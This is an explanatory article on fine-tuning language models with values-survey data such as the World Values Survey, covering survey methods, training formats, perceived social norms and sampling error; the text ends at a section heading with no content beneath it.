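# Training Language Models on Values Surveys: What It Teaches Them About Social and Cultural Context

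## What values surveys record and how models are trained on them

A values survey is a questionnaire that asks a sample of people what they think is important, right or acceptable, usually with fixed answer options. Social scientists have run such surveys across many countries since the early 1980s, mostly to compare societies and track how they change. More recently, AI researchers have taken language models, which are programs that have learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next, and trained them further on survey questions and people's answers. The researchers hope this survey training will help the models understand the societies surveyed.

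For that hope to come true, the sample has to represent the population, the answers have to reflect values that people really hold, and those values have to be at least somewhat related to what people do. The model also has to learn more than how to fill in a questionnaire. Much of this depends on the details of what interviewers ask and what the model then receives.

### The World Values Survey

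Researchers who train or test language models on survey answers use the World Values Survey (WVS) more than any other survey. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and national teams have since completed seven waves of interviews. A non-profit association coordinates the work from Vienna and keeps the data archive in Madrid, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Association (WVSA)* page. Most of the money comes from outside the association, and a principal investigator in each country has to raise funds for the local interviews. The wave 7 funders on the World Values Survey's *Funding Partners* list include the National Science Foundation in the United States, the Gates Foundation in Nigeria, and the World Bank in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan. Whether a country appears in a wave therefore depends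 partly on whether someone can fund the interviews there.

The interview is normally face to face in the respondent's home. An interviewer reads out the questions, shows a card with the answer options for some of them, and records a number on paper or on a computer. *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, reports that in wave 7, as of December 2021, interviewers used a computer for 49.9% of interviews and paper for 34.5%, while 10.3% of respondents answered on the web, 5.2% by post and 0.1% by telephone. The interviews that were not face to face were mostly in rich countries. According to the dataset record of the World Values Survey, the teams in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States did no face-to-face interviews, so American respondents typically filled in a web form, while Nigerian respondents answered an interviewer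 at home. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

Everyone in wave 7 gets the same 290 questions, and some people get a few more about their own country or region. In *WorldValuesBench*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) count 259 questions on the respondent's views, under twelve headings including happiness, trust, corruption, migration, religion and politics. The other 31 cover the respondent's own circumstances, such as age, income and religion. Most answer scales are short. People rate the importance of leisure time from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), and rate how justifiable abortion or homosexuality is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Inglehart's values*, a list of question wordings, includes one on whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad, or something the respondent doesn't mind.

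WVS Indonesia has published the recollections of interviewers for the current wave. One interviewer describes how a simple question would turn into a longer story about someone's daily life, beliefs or personal struggles. The main data file does not include these stories. Researchers download microdata, a table with one row per respondent and one column per question, in which each cell holds a number (with negative codes for "don't know" and for no answer).

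Wave 7 began in Bolivia in January 2017. Its official dates are 2017–2022, but the final update added 2023 interviews from India. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice dates that update to April 2024. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page from GESIS, the German social science archive, lists 97,220 respondents for the wave in 66 countries and territories, an average of just under 1,500 each. Papers that used an earlier release cite 64 countries and somewhat fewer respondents.

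Wave 8 of the World Values Survey (WVS) is under way, but model builders cannot use it yet. Fieldwork started in Canada and Thailand in early 2024. A year later, in a call for more national investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) gave a target of over 80 countries and a closing date of 2026, though teams in Germany, Mexico, Singapore and elsewhere were still looking for funds. That date now looks optimistic, because *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a grant record with a later final report, gives the end of 2028 as the expected finish for the whole wave. It also describes 4,000 interviews in South Africa in late 2024. In Britain, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announced a £1m grant for a survey in 2026. In July 2026 the download menu on the World Values Survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page still stopped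 at wave 7. Models trained on the latest public WVS wave therefore use answers from 2017 to 2023.

Much of the new wave of the World Values Survey will be comparable with the previous one. *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, a call for proposals published by the International Political Science Association, set out a plan to repeat about 60% of the questions.

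### Other questionnaires

The European Values Study (EVS) is a related survey that predates the WVS. Its last round interviewed 59,438 people in 36 countries, and because the two questionnaires share a core set of questions, researchers can merge the responses into one file of 156,658 respondents. Interviews take about an hour, according to the EVS's *Methodology EVS 2017* page. A new round began in December 2025, according to the EVS's *Survey 2026* outline, and the two organisations have agreed to collect data together in Europe.

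Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, runs international surveys that focus more on current affairs. According to its *Methodology* (2026), the spring 2026 round used telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. Pew's *Social media and democracy around the world* reports that people in 34 of 37 countries tend to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. That is an opinion about the future, and it is not clear that a model that learns it has learned a value.

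In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who cares about being rich or about following tradition, and rate how much that person is like them. Researchers combine the ratings into scores on ten basic values, including security and achievement. Geert Hofstede's questionnaire grew out of surveys of IBM employees around 1970, and its questions are mostly about work. Hofstede intended its scores, on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power), to describe countries rather than individuals.

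### How ten answers become two scores

Many papers on language models describe a country's values by its place on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel based on answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement, measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and concerns how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

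The standard version uses ten survey items. The first axis combines five of them: the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of whether people would rather teach children obedience and faith or independence and determination. The second axis combines happiness, trust in other people, the justifiability of homosexuality, whether the respondent has signed or would sign a petition, and whether economic and physical security should come before free speech and a say in government.

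The reduction goes roughly like this. An analyst averages each item within each country, which leaves ten numbers per country, and puts them on a common footing by subtracting the mean across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the result $z_{cj}$ for country $c$ and item $j$. Items tend to move together: where people rate God as very important, they also tend to reject abortion. Factor analysis uses these correlations to find two sets of weights $w_j$, one per axis, and a country's score on an axis is then

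$$S_c = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j z_{cj}.$$

A last step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes so that each item counts heavily on one and as little as possible on the other. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, describes the country scores this way.

The map is stable, but it leaves out much of the variation in people's values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that two dimensions accounted for over half of the cross-national variance in more than twenty variables, and that the same two reappeared in data from 1995–1998 with 23 more countries. The World Values Survey makes the stronger claim that human belief systems "boil down to" these dimensions, which a figure of "over half" does not support. The figure also describes only differences between country averages, so it does not measure how much people within a country disagree.

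### Why developers turned to surveys

Developers can place a language model on the map by giving it the WVS questions and scoring its answers like a country's. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, did this with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. When they asked it to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. When they asked it to answer as the average person of a named country, its answers moved towards that country but did not reach it. Across a dozen or so current models, such prompts predicted British answers fairly well and those of less represented countries such as Ghana much worse. This pattern favours populations that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Earlier models also did poorly, but their errors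 were less patterned. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, found that a small multilingual model's answers correlated poorly with WVS results in all 13 languages they used. Such errors led developers to survey data. The WVS appealed to them because it holds real answers from dozens of countries in machine-readable form and is free to download, though the dataset record rules out commercial use.

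### Fine-tuning, and three ways to write a training example

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next word. For each example, the training program feeds in the question, finds the probability $p$ that the model assigned to the desired answer, and adjusts the weights to raise it. The program usually does this by reducing a penalty, $-\ln p$, which is close to 0 when $p$ is near 1, 1.39 when $p$ is 0.25, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

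Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects last. A persona prompt doesn't change the weights. It describes a person (age, sex, country and so on) and has the model answer as that person. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, as Abels and colleagues point out, while anyone can write a prompt.

Developers still have to decide what counts as the desired answer when a thousand people have given different ones. Suppose that people in two countries answered the question about leisure time as follows (all numbers are invented).

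| Answer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very important | 30% | 50% |
| 2, rather important | 40% | 10% |
| 3, not very important | 20% | 10% |
| 4, not at all important | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The simplest format treats a country's average answer as the correct one. The model is given a question with an instruction to answer as someone from country A, and is trained to produce "2". After rounding, the target for country B is also "2", although only one respondent in ten there gave that answer. The two countries therefore have the same target answer even though their responses differ a good deal. The advantage of this format is that the dataset is small, with fewer than 16,000 examples for all 66 countries of wave 7 and about 240 questions.

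A developer can instead turn every single answer into an example and pair it with a persona prompt. A 34-year-old woman in a village in country A, with secondary schooling, said 1, so the model reads that description and has to produce "1". Another woman of the same age, schooling and village said 3, and the same description now goes with "3". The contradiction is harmless, and even useful. If a share $f_k$ of the people behind one prompt gave answer $k$, and the model gives that answer probability $p_k$, the average penalty over all of them is

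$$L = -\sum_k f_k \ln p_k,$$

and this is smallest when $p_k = f_k$ for every answer. Suppose the prompt names only country A. A model that puts 97% on "2" and 1% on each other answer pays 2.78 on average, a model that spreads its bets evenly pays 1.39, and one that reproduces the real shares pays 1.28. Training on individuals thus pulls the model towards the whole range of answers, at least where many respondents fit the same description. The more detail a persona contains, the fewer people fit it, and the model has to fill in from people who are merely similar. Zhao and colleagues urge caution here, since one participant's values may not represent any group to which that person belongs.

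Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the response distribution itself, the share of a population that chose each answer. The target for country A is then the full set of 30, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. The penalty is often the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k f_k \ln (f_k/p_k)$, which equals $L$ minus a constant, so for a single group the ideal result is the same as with individual answers. In practice, the methods differ because a developer who works with distributions chooses the groups in advance and can correct for people whom the sample over-represents. Using distributions also avoids the noise of single answers, although the shares in a small group are noisy themselves. With either method, training on each question separately gives the model little information about how one person's answers are related, for instance whether the people who value leisure are also the ones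 who distrust the government.

### From a data file to 21 million examples

WorldValuesBench, the dataset that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is an example of how survey microdata is prepared for a model. They started with a release of wave 7 that had 94,728 participants and dropped the rows that shared a single interview number, which left 93,278. They turned the columns on the interview and the respondent into 42 background questions and replaced the number codes with words, so that a code for schooling became "upper secondary education". They kept 239 questions from the 259 columns on people's views. They dropped the rest because the answers had no natural order, the question was specific to one region, or it made no sense without the question before it.

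They also fixed some scales. One question coded "better off" as 1, "worse off" as 2 and "about the same" as 3, so they moved "about the same" to the middle. They treated "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data. This is sensible for a prediction task, but it leaves the model's training data with no record that some people had no opinion or preferred not to give one.

Each remaining answer becomes one training example, in which the model receives the person's background and the question and has to predict the answer as a number. The 21,492,393 examples come from fewer than 100,000 people, who gave about 230 answers each. In a typical prompt from the project, "Person X" was interviewed in China, lives in an urban area and has upper secondary education. The model has to predict how Person X would rate the importance of leisure time and explain the choice in up to 30 words.

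To score a model, Zhao and colleagues rescale every answer to between 0 and 1 and compute the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human ones. This is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. They prefer it to the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers 1, a model that answers 2 should score better than one that answers 10. In the invented example, a model that always answers "2" is 0.23 away from country A and 0.40 away from country B. A model trained perfectly on averages would therefore miss both countries by more than 0.2, the loosest threshold the paper highlights in its results.

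Zhao and colleagues tested only prompted models, but they split the data so that others could train on it. They randomly assigned 65,294 people to a training set and about 14,000 to each of the validation and test sets. Because they split the data by person, all three sets contain the same 239 questions and probably the same countries. A model trained on one set and tested on another is therefore tested on new people but on the same questions.

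## What an accurate understanding of a social context requires

Researchers tend to measure how well a model fits a culture with scores they can calculate from survey data. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces the distribution of a group's values. It compares the share of a population in favour of something with the share of the model's responses in favour, and treats a high correlation across topics as a sign of alignment. This is reasonable to measure, but it is much narrower than what people usually mean by understanding a society. Someone who has lived in a town for years may know when not to mention divorce without knowing what percentage of residents approve of it.

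*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that collecting data by nationality or language turns cultures into static stereotypes and ignores how much depends on context. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which relies on the WVS, concedes that treating country averages as the truth "fixes a partial view as the reference". Separating five things a model might be able to do helps show what this partial view leaves out.

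### Five abilities and one job offer

Suppose a woman of 26 lives with her parents in a provincial town, and an employer in the capital has offered her a job. She wants to take it, and asks a chatbot how to tell her father. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The model may be able to predict her country's average answer. If 70% of people there agree that an unmarried daughter can live away from home for work, the model's answer can show her that her wish is fairly ordinary. But a national average is only weak evidence of what her father in particular thinks.

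A model is more helpful if it can reproduce the disagreements behind the average. The 70% might include 90% of people under 30 but only 45% of men over 55. A model that has learned this can infer that the daughter and her father belong to groups with different views, and that it should ask about him before advising her.

Her father might also have no personal objection, but refuse because he expects the neighbours to think badly of the family. He would then be responding to a perceived norm, which is what people believe others in their community approve of or do. This may differ from what those others privately think. A model that treats his worry as a personal objection will help her prepare arguments about women's independence that he already accepts.

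An accurate understanding also includes knowing what is fitting. She could ask for permission or announce a decision, and she could speak to him alone or let an uncle mention it first. Two families could give identical answers to every survey question about women and work and still differ on which of these is rude. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested three models on judgements of this kind. When the prompt named only the country, the models picked the right option from a list 75.6% to 87.3% of the time, but their open-ended answers fitted the culture only 58.2% to 74.5% of the time. Naming the value at stake as well as the country raised the open-ended figure by 8 to 13 points. This helped the models identify the relevant aspect of the situation, but the value was not enough by itself to determine what to do.

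She also wants to know what her father will actually do, since he may say no for a week and then drive her to the station. People's stated values often predict their behaviour only loosely, which psychologists call the value-action gap.

A values survey gives direct evidence of the average answer and of where respondents disagree. A model trained on the survey has to use those answers, or what it learned elsewhere, to infer what people think the norms are, what conduct is fitting and how people behave.

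### Knowing a value and adopting it

An anthropologist can report that most people in a village think divorce is wrong without agreeing with them. Language models can make a similar distinction, up to a point. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 WVS questions in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. Some prompts mentioned that the user came from a given country, some told the model to answer as a person from there, and some asked it to predict what such a person would say. The researchers measured how far each response was from the real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

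When the prompt mentioned no country, GPT-5.4's responses to the English questions were about 0.34 away from the target country's answers. The distance was still 0.34 when the prompt described the user, 0.31 when the model played a local person, and 0.27 when it made a prediction. It could not have reached zero, because a single response can't match a population whose members disagree. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it did no better than role play. So at least three of the models had information about these countries that they used less when playing a local than when predicting. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model ought to move towards a country's answers. It clearly should when making a prediction, but it is much less clear that a chatbot should become stricter about divorce because its user is Egyptian.

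Survey training can blur the distinction between knowing how a group answers a question and giving that answer as one's own, because fine-tuning only raises the probability of a certain answer after a certain prompt. If the prompt asks what people in country A would say, the model can learn a fact about country A, but if it contains just the question, the model learns to give country A's answer to anyone who asks.

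Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied the second situation with questions from an American opinion panel. They kept the questions on which two groups had different majority answers, for instance 200 on which Democrats and Republicans differed. They had 25 rewordings of each training question, and built training sets in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. After training they counted the questions on which a model gave the Democratic majority answer, $n_D$, and the Republican one, $n_R$, and computed

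$$A = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}.$$

A model that copied the mixture would have an $A$ equal to the Democratic share of its training set. On the questions covered in training, $A$ was further from one half than that share was, so the models exaggerated whichever side had the majority. They did this less when they reasoned before answering. Their answers also shifted on questions outside the training set, though by a smaller amount. The researchers then used these models to teach smaller ones, which picked up the preference even when the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions.

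The models were small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the groups were American ones rather than countries. Still, the result is hard to describe as knowledge about Democrats or Republicans. A further round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed the preference. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left much more of it in place.

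Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested models on a task less like a questionnaire. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had three small models rate how much each statement motivated them. They then trained a separate copy of each model to give the lowest rating to one of the values, and asked the copies to judge quarrels that people had described on a Reddit forum. For example, a copy trained to care less about security should be more willing to blame someone who refuses a friend a large loan. On average, the judgements moved in the expected direction in all three models, except on conformity. The researchers chose the ratings themselves rather than taking them from any population, but the experiment shows that training on first-person survey answers can change how a model judges people. A developer who only wanted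 to teach a model about a country might not expect this.

Such changes are also most likely during fine-tuning on given answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models through their training and found that this stage largely set the values they expressed, often very early, and that later preference training changed them little. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training in even positive or neutral values sometimes made models less safe. A developer who wants a model to learn about a population's values without adopting them should therefore name the population in every training prompt, and afterwards check that the model's answers to questions that don't name a population have not changed.

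### What Saudi husbands thought other husbands thought

The invented case of the father resembles a well-documented real one. In 2017 fewer than 15% of Saudi women had a job, and by custom a husband usually made the final decision about whether his wife took one. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied whether husbands themselves objected to women working outside the home or only thought that other men did.

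In October 2017, researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in 17 sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. They answered anonymously on their phones, and every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. Each man agreed or disagreed with the statement that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

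In total, 87% agreed. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated agreement in their own session. The economists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most people privately hold a view but believe that most others hold the opposite one. An average guess of 63% doesn't quite fit that definition, since it is still a majority. But when the economists later asked men who had received no information to guess about people in their neighbourhood in general, the average was 44%.

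The researchers showed a random half of the men how the men in their session had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
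| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% | Yes |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | Yes |
| Wife interviewed for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% | Yes |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% | No |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% | Yes |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% | Yes |

Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had guessed too low, but did not rise among those who had guessed too high. This is consistent with the men reacting to news about each other, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The later outcomes also rely on what husbands said about their wives, and the study was too small to show whether more of the women ended up with jobs.

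In early 2020 the researchers ran another experiment with a Saudi survey company, which had recruited 291 women to interview people by telephone from home for a day. The company offered them the choice of interviewing people in shopping malls instead, for 20% more pay plus transport. Before choosing, half of the women heard that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women who heard this, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up to do the job, compared with 18% and 15% of those who didn't.

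The researchers used the national survey, which covered about 1,500 married men, to test whether men claimed to support women's work because it sounded modern. Of the men asked directly, 82% agreed with the statement about women working. Others saw a list of four statements, including that one, and reported only how many they agreed with. A comparison group saw the list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts put support for women working at 80%, without any man having to reveal his own view. That is too close to 82% for a wish to sound modern to explain much of the stated support. In the same survey, 92% of the men who guessed how others had answered guessed too low.

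Many men may misjudge each other's views because they rarely discuss them. In a separate survey of 703 married men, 59% said that their male friends and relatives discussed the subject rarely or very rarely. Men who reported discussing it very rarely underestimated support by 40 points on average, while those who reported discussing it very often underestimated it by 4. This is only a correlation, and the misperception might cause the silence, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to keep quiet.

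The men in the hotel were young and had at least some college education, so they don't represent all Saudi husbands. The researchers also could not rule out that the news changed a few men's own opinions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a follow-up with students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation among both men and women, but found different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. So even on one topic in one city, people's perceptions of what others think depend on the exact question.

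### Sixty countries

Saudi Arabia might have been an unusual case, so two of the same economists and three colleagues used the Gallup World Poll to study the question in 60 countries. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) covers 66,214 people in nationally representative samples from 2020 and 2021. Some respondents said whether women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and others said whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. All of them then guessed how many of 100 random men, and how many of 100 random women, in their country would agree.

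On average across countries, 91.3% of people supported women's freedom to work, but people underestimated this figure by 20.6 points. They underestimated it in every country, from 7.2 points in Indonesia to 32.6 in Tanzania. Most of the error concerned men, whose support people underestimated by 28.6 points on average. In Turkey and Tanzania, more than 80% of men were in favour, but people there thought fewer than half were.

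People's errors were less uniform when they guessed how many others supported giving women priority in leadership. They underestimated support in most countries but overestimated it in 20, most of all in Poland, where the guesses were 20 points too high. The economists attribute much of this to a tendency to overestimate how common the minority view is, whether that view is opposition to something nearly everyone supports or support for something most people oppose. People also exaggerate the differences between men and women. A developer therefore cannot estimate perceived norms by subtracting 20 points from every measure of private opinion.

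A father's beliefs about his whole country can affect his worries about his own street. In an experiment with about 500 people in Texas, participants learned that American men's support for priority hiring was about 11 points higher than they had thought. They then raised their estimates for men in Texas, and for their own male co-workers, by almost 8 points.

Suppose a developer trains a model on anonymous answers from Saudi husbands, and the training works perfectly. The model will correctly report that more than 80% of young husbands support women working outside the home. But in the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who did. The 80% figure would mislead a woman who asks the model why so few of her neighbours have office jobs, or how people will react if she takes one. Part of what held the men back was a belief about each other, which their private opinions do not reveal,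 so even an accurate average of private values can misdescribe the situation in which people act.

Models respond strongly to the norm they are given. When *The Culture Within* gave its three models a norm that contradicted the real one, the share of fitting answers fell to between 16% and 43%, lower in every model than with no cultural information. Misjudging a norm is the same kind of error, though it would usually be milder.

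Private opinions are still useful. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 60-country paper, reports that female employment correlates with both actual and perceived support. Perceived and actual support also rise together across countries, so a model that has learned the private figures can roughly predict where the perceived norm is more permissive. In both Saudi experiments, hearing the private figure changed what people did. A model that had learned both figures could tell the woman that most men would not mind, and that most of them don't know this about each other. To learn both, it would need data in which people report their own views and their community's separately, like the data collected from participants in four Asian countries for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).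 The WVS mostly collects respondents' own views.

### The argument for survey training

The hope behind survey training can be written as an argument with five premises.

1. The people in the sample represent the population.
2. They answer truthfully, and the same answer means the same thing in every country compared.
3. The values that they state guide what they do.
4. Training passes their answers on to the model faithfully, including the disagreements.
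5. What the model learns carries over to situations that the questionnaire does not cover.

If all of this holds, the conclusion is that a model trained on survey answers understands the social context of the people surveyed.

How many of the argument's premises a developer needs depends on the model's purpose. If the model only has to predict how a country will answer next year's survey, a representative sample and faithful training are nearly enough. It hardly matters whether people answer truthfully, as long as they distort their answers in the same way next year. If the model has to advise the woman with the job offer, the developer needs all five premises. Even then the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model can faithfully learn truthful, representative answers about private values and still miss the perceived norm. To cover that norm, the developer has to choose a survey that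 includes questions about what people think others think, as the Gallup poll did.

The argument is fairly strong, mainly because the alternative is to rely on web text, which nobody designed to represent a population. Yao and colleagues describe the material that models learn from as culturally imbalanced, and call social-science surveys "population-grounded". The imbalance has clear effects on models' answers. In *The Culture Within*, models that received no cultural information gave fitting answers for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than for other countries. Abels and colleagues found a Western leaning in Gemma 4, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation that found a similar leaning in five older GPT models.

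A survey team, by contrast, decides in advance whom to interview and seeks them out, including people who never post anything. It asks a farmer and a journalist the same questions and can give their answers equal weight. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) uses WVS answers for both training and testing, on the grounds that the sample is globally representative and interviewers use local languages. The claim that the sample is representative still needs testing, but even a flawed sample of this kind has a known design that researchers can inspect and correct, unlike a scrape of the web.

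The Saudi evidence adds a stronger reason. Most of the husbands rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives, and it took an anonymous questionnaire to show that they weren't against it. A model that learned only from what such men say or write for each other could easily have concluded that they were.

Text is also a poor source where people pass on what they know by word of mouth. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) argues this about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, and warns that a model can be fluent in their language while replacing their history with something generic and foreign. Its remedy was to go to the community and build a test in six domains from knowledge that Igbo people had verified, without using an outside template. This supports asking people directly, but gives less support to asking them 290 questions that researchers wrote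 for the whole world.

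## Whom a survey sample represents

The first premise of the argument for survey training is that people who answer a survey resemble those who don't. The technical reports of the World Values Survey (WVS) allow a partial check of this premise. They record how a national team got from a whole population to about 1,200 interviews, and at which steps it lost people.

### From a population to a data file

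Many countries have no interviews. The WVS has run surveys in almost 100 countries that hold almost 90% of the world's population, according to Voxdash's *World Values Survey wave 7*, a data portal page that copies the survey's own description. Those figures must include earlier waves, since wave 7 covered only 66 countries and territories. The plan was to reach 80, according to the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. Training a model on wave 7 alone therefore leaves out answers from at least 127 of the 193 members of the United Nations.

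A survey team may not be able to reach every part of a country. The World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on Myanmar covers 11 of the country's 15 states and regions. The team left out some areas because they were unsafe and others because few people live there. Towards the end of the fieldwork, it reƿlaced Rakhine State with a region in the south because of fighting. The areas it reached hold 91% of the population. Many of the other 9% live close to a war and may well have different views on security or the government. The team also deleted some questions it considered too sensitive for Myanmar. In South Korea, the World Values Survey left out Jeju Island, which has under 1% of the population. This hardly affects the national figures, but a model can't learn anything about Jeju from the survey.

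Survey teams next choose households and people, using procedures that differ from country to country (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, 2020, *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set*). In *World Values Survey 7* (2020), Social Weather Stations, the polling institute that ran the Philippine survey, describes a typical design for a team without a list of every adult. The institute drew 120 villages and urban neighbourhoods at random, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection. In each, interviewers started from a landmark such as a school, a chapel or a basketball court and called at households at fixed intervals until they had ten interviews. They used a random selection table to pick one adult per household.

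Interviewers often did not find that adult at home. They contacted 3,680 households in a week to get 1,200 interviews. The selected adult was away in 1,065 cases and refused in 345. Interviewers went back once and then moved on to another household, so only 470 interviews took place in the households originally selected, and the other 730 took place in replacements.

Social Weather Stations reports that 45% of eligible people completed an interview. This response rate leaves out 506 households where interviewers never established whether anyone was eligible. If all of those households had included someone eligible, the rate would be 38%. The reported rate was 31% in the capital region and 58% in rural areas, and 39% among men and 54% among women. The finished sample is balanced by sex, with exactly 600 men and 600 women, but men who are at home twice in one week in December may differ from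 men who aren't, for instance in whether they have a job.

Refusals and absences bias a result to the extent that the missing people would have answered differently. If a share $r$ responds, the error is

$$(1-r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{respondents}} - \bar{y}_{\text{missing}}).$$

Suppose 60% of the Filipinos who took part approve of something, but only 50% of those who didn't take part do. With a response rate of 45%, the true figure is 54.5%, so the survey is 5.5 points too high. Nobody knows how much the two groups actually differ, because the second group did not answer.

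Published response rates are hard to compare because surveys calculate them differently. The Myanmar report gives 70.9%, which is the number of completed interviews divided by all recorded outcomes, including households with no eligible member. The Philippine rate would fall from 45% to 33% by that method, and Myanmar's would rise to about 89% by the Philippine method. Myanmar's rate is much higher either way, but a developer who compared the published figures of 45% and 71% would underestimate the difference.

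Analysts then use weights to correct for known imbalances. In Myanmar, they took each combination of region, sex and urban or rural residence, and divided its adult population by the number of people interviewed in it. A rural woman interviewed in Nay Pyi Taw, the territory around the capital, represents about 44,000 adults, while one in Tanintharyi, in the south, represents about 15,000. These weights don't account for age or schooling. They also can't correct the results if the people who were out think differently from people of the same sex and region who were at home.

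### Sampling error and the design effect

Even a sample without any of these problems would miss the true figure by chance. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection independently of everyone else, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share who gave the answer and $n$ is the number of respondents. With 1,200 people and an even split, this is 2.83 percentage points, the figure that both the Philippine and the Burmese reports give.

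Neither sample was a simple random one, though. Interviewers worked in clusters of ten people per neighbourhood in the Philippines and twelve in Myanmar, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the twelfth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For clusters of $m$ people it is roughly

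$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_c,$$

where $\rho_c$ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. If 9% of the variation lies between villages and the team interviews twelve people in each, the design effect is 2. The margin of error then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

| Number of people | Example | Margin, simple random sample | Margin, design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | A national sample | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |
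| 300 | One of four areas of the Philippines | ±5.7 | ±8.0 |
| 60 | Tanintharyi, Myanmar | ±12.7 | ±17.9 |
| 24 | Nay Pyi Taw, Myanmar | ±20.0 | ±28.3 |

The report on Myanmar gives a design effect of 1.02, which accounts only for uneven weights. The report leaves out clustering because the effect of clustering differs from question to question, and states that the true margins of error are somewhat higher.

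The World Values Survey requires an effective sample of at least 1,200 in countries with more than two million people. The effective sample is the number of interviews divided by the design effect. The threshold is 1,000 for smaller countries and 1,500 for very large ones such as China, and the World Values Survey lists only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay as having planned to fall short in wave 7. But a team that does exactly 1,200 interviews meets the 1,200 threshold only if its design effect is 1. If the design effect is 2, the Philippine and Burmese samples, with about 1,200 interviews each, have an effective sample of only about 600.

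National averages are still fairly reliable, since a margin of 4 points rarely changes the overall description of a country, but subgroup figures are not. If half of the 60 respondents in Tanintharyi approve of something, the true figure could easily be a third or two thirds. The sample for Kayin State, which has almost a million adults, is 36 people from three places in a single township.

### The dispute over copied interviews

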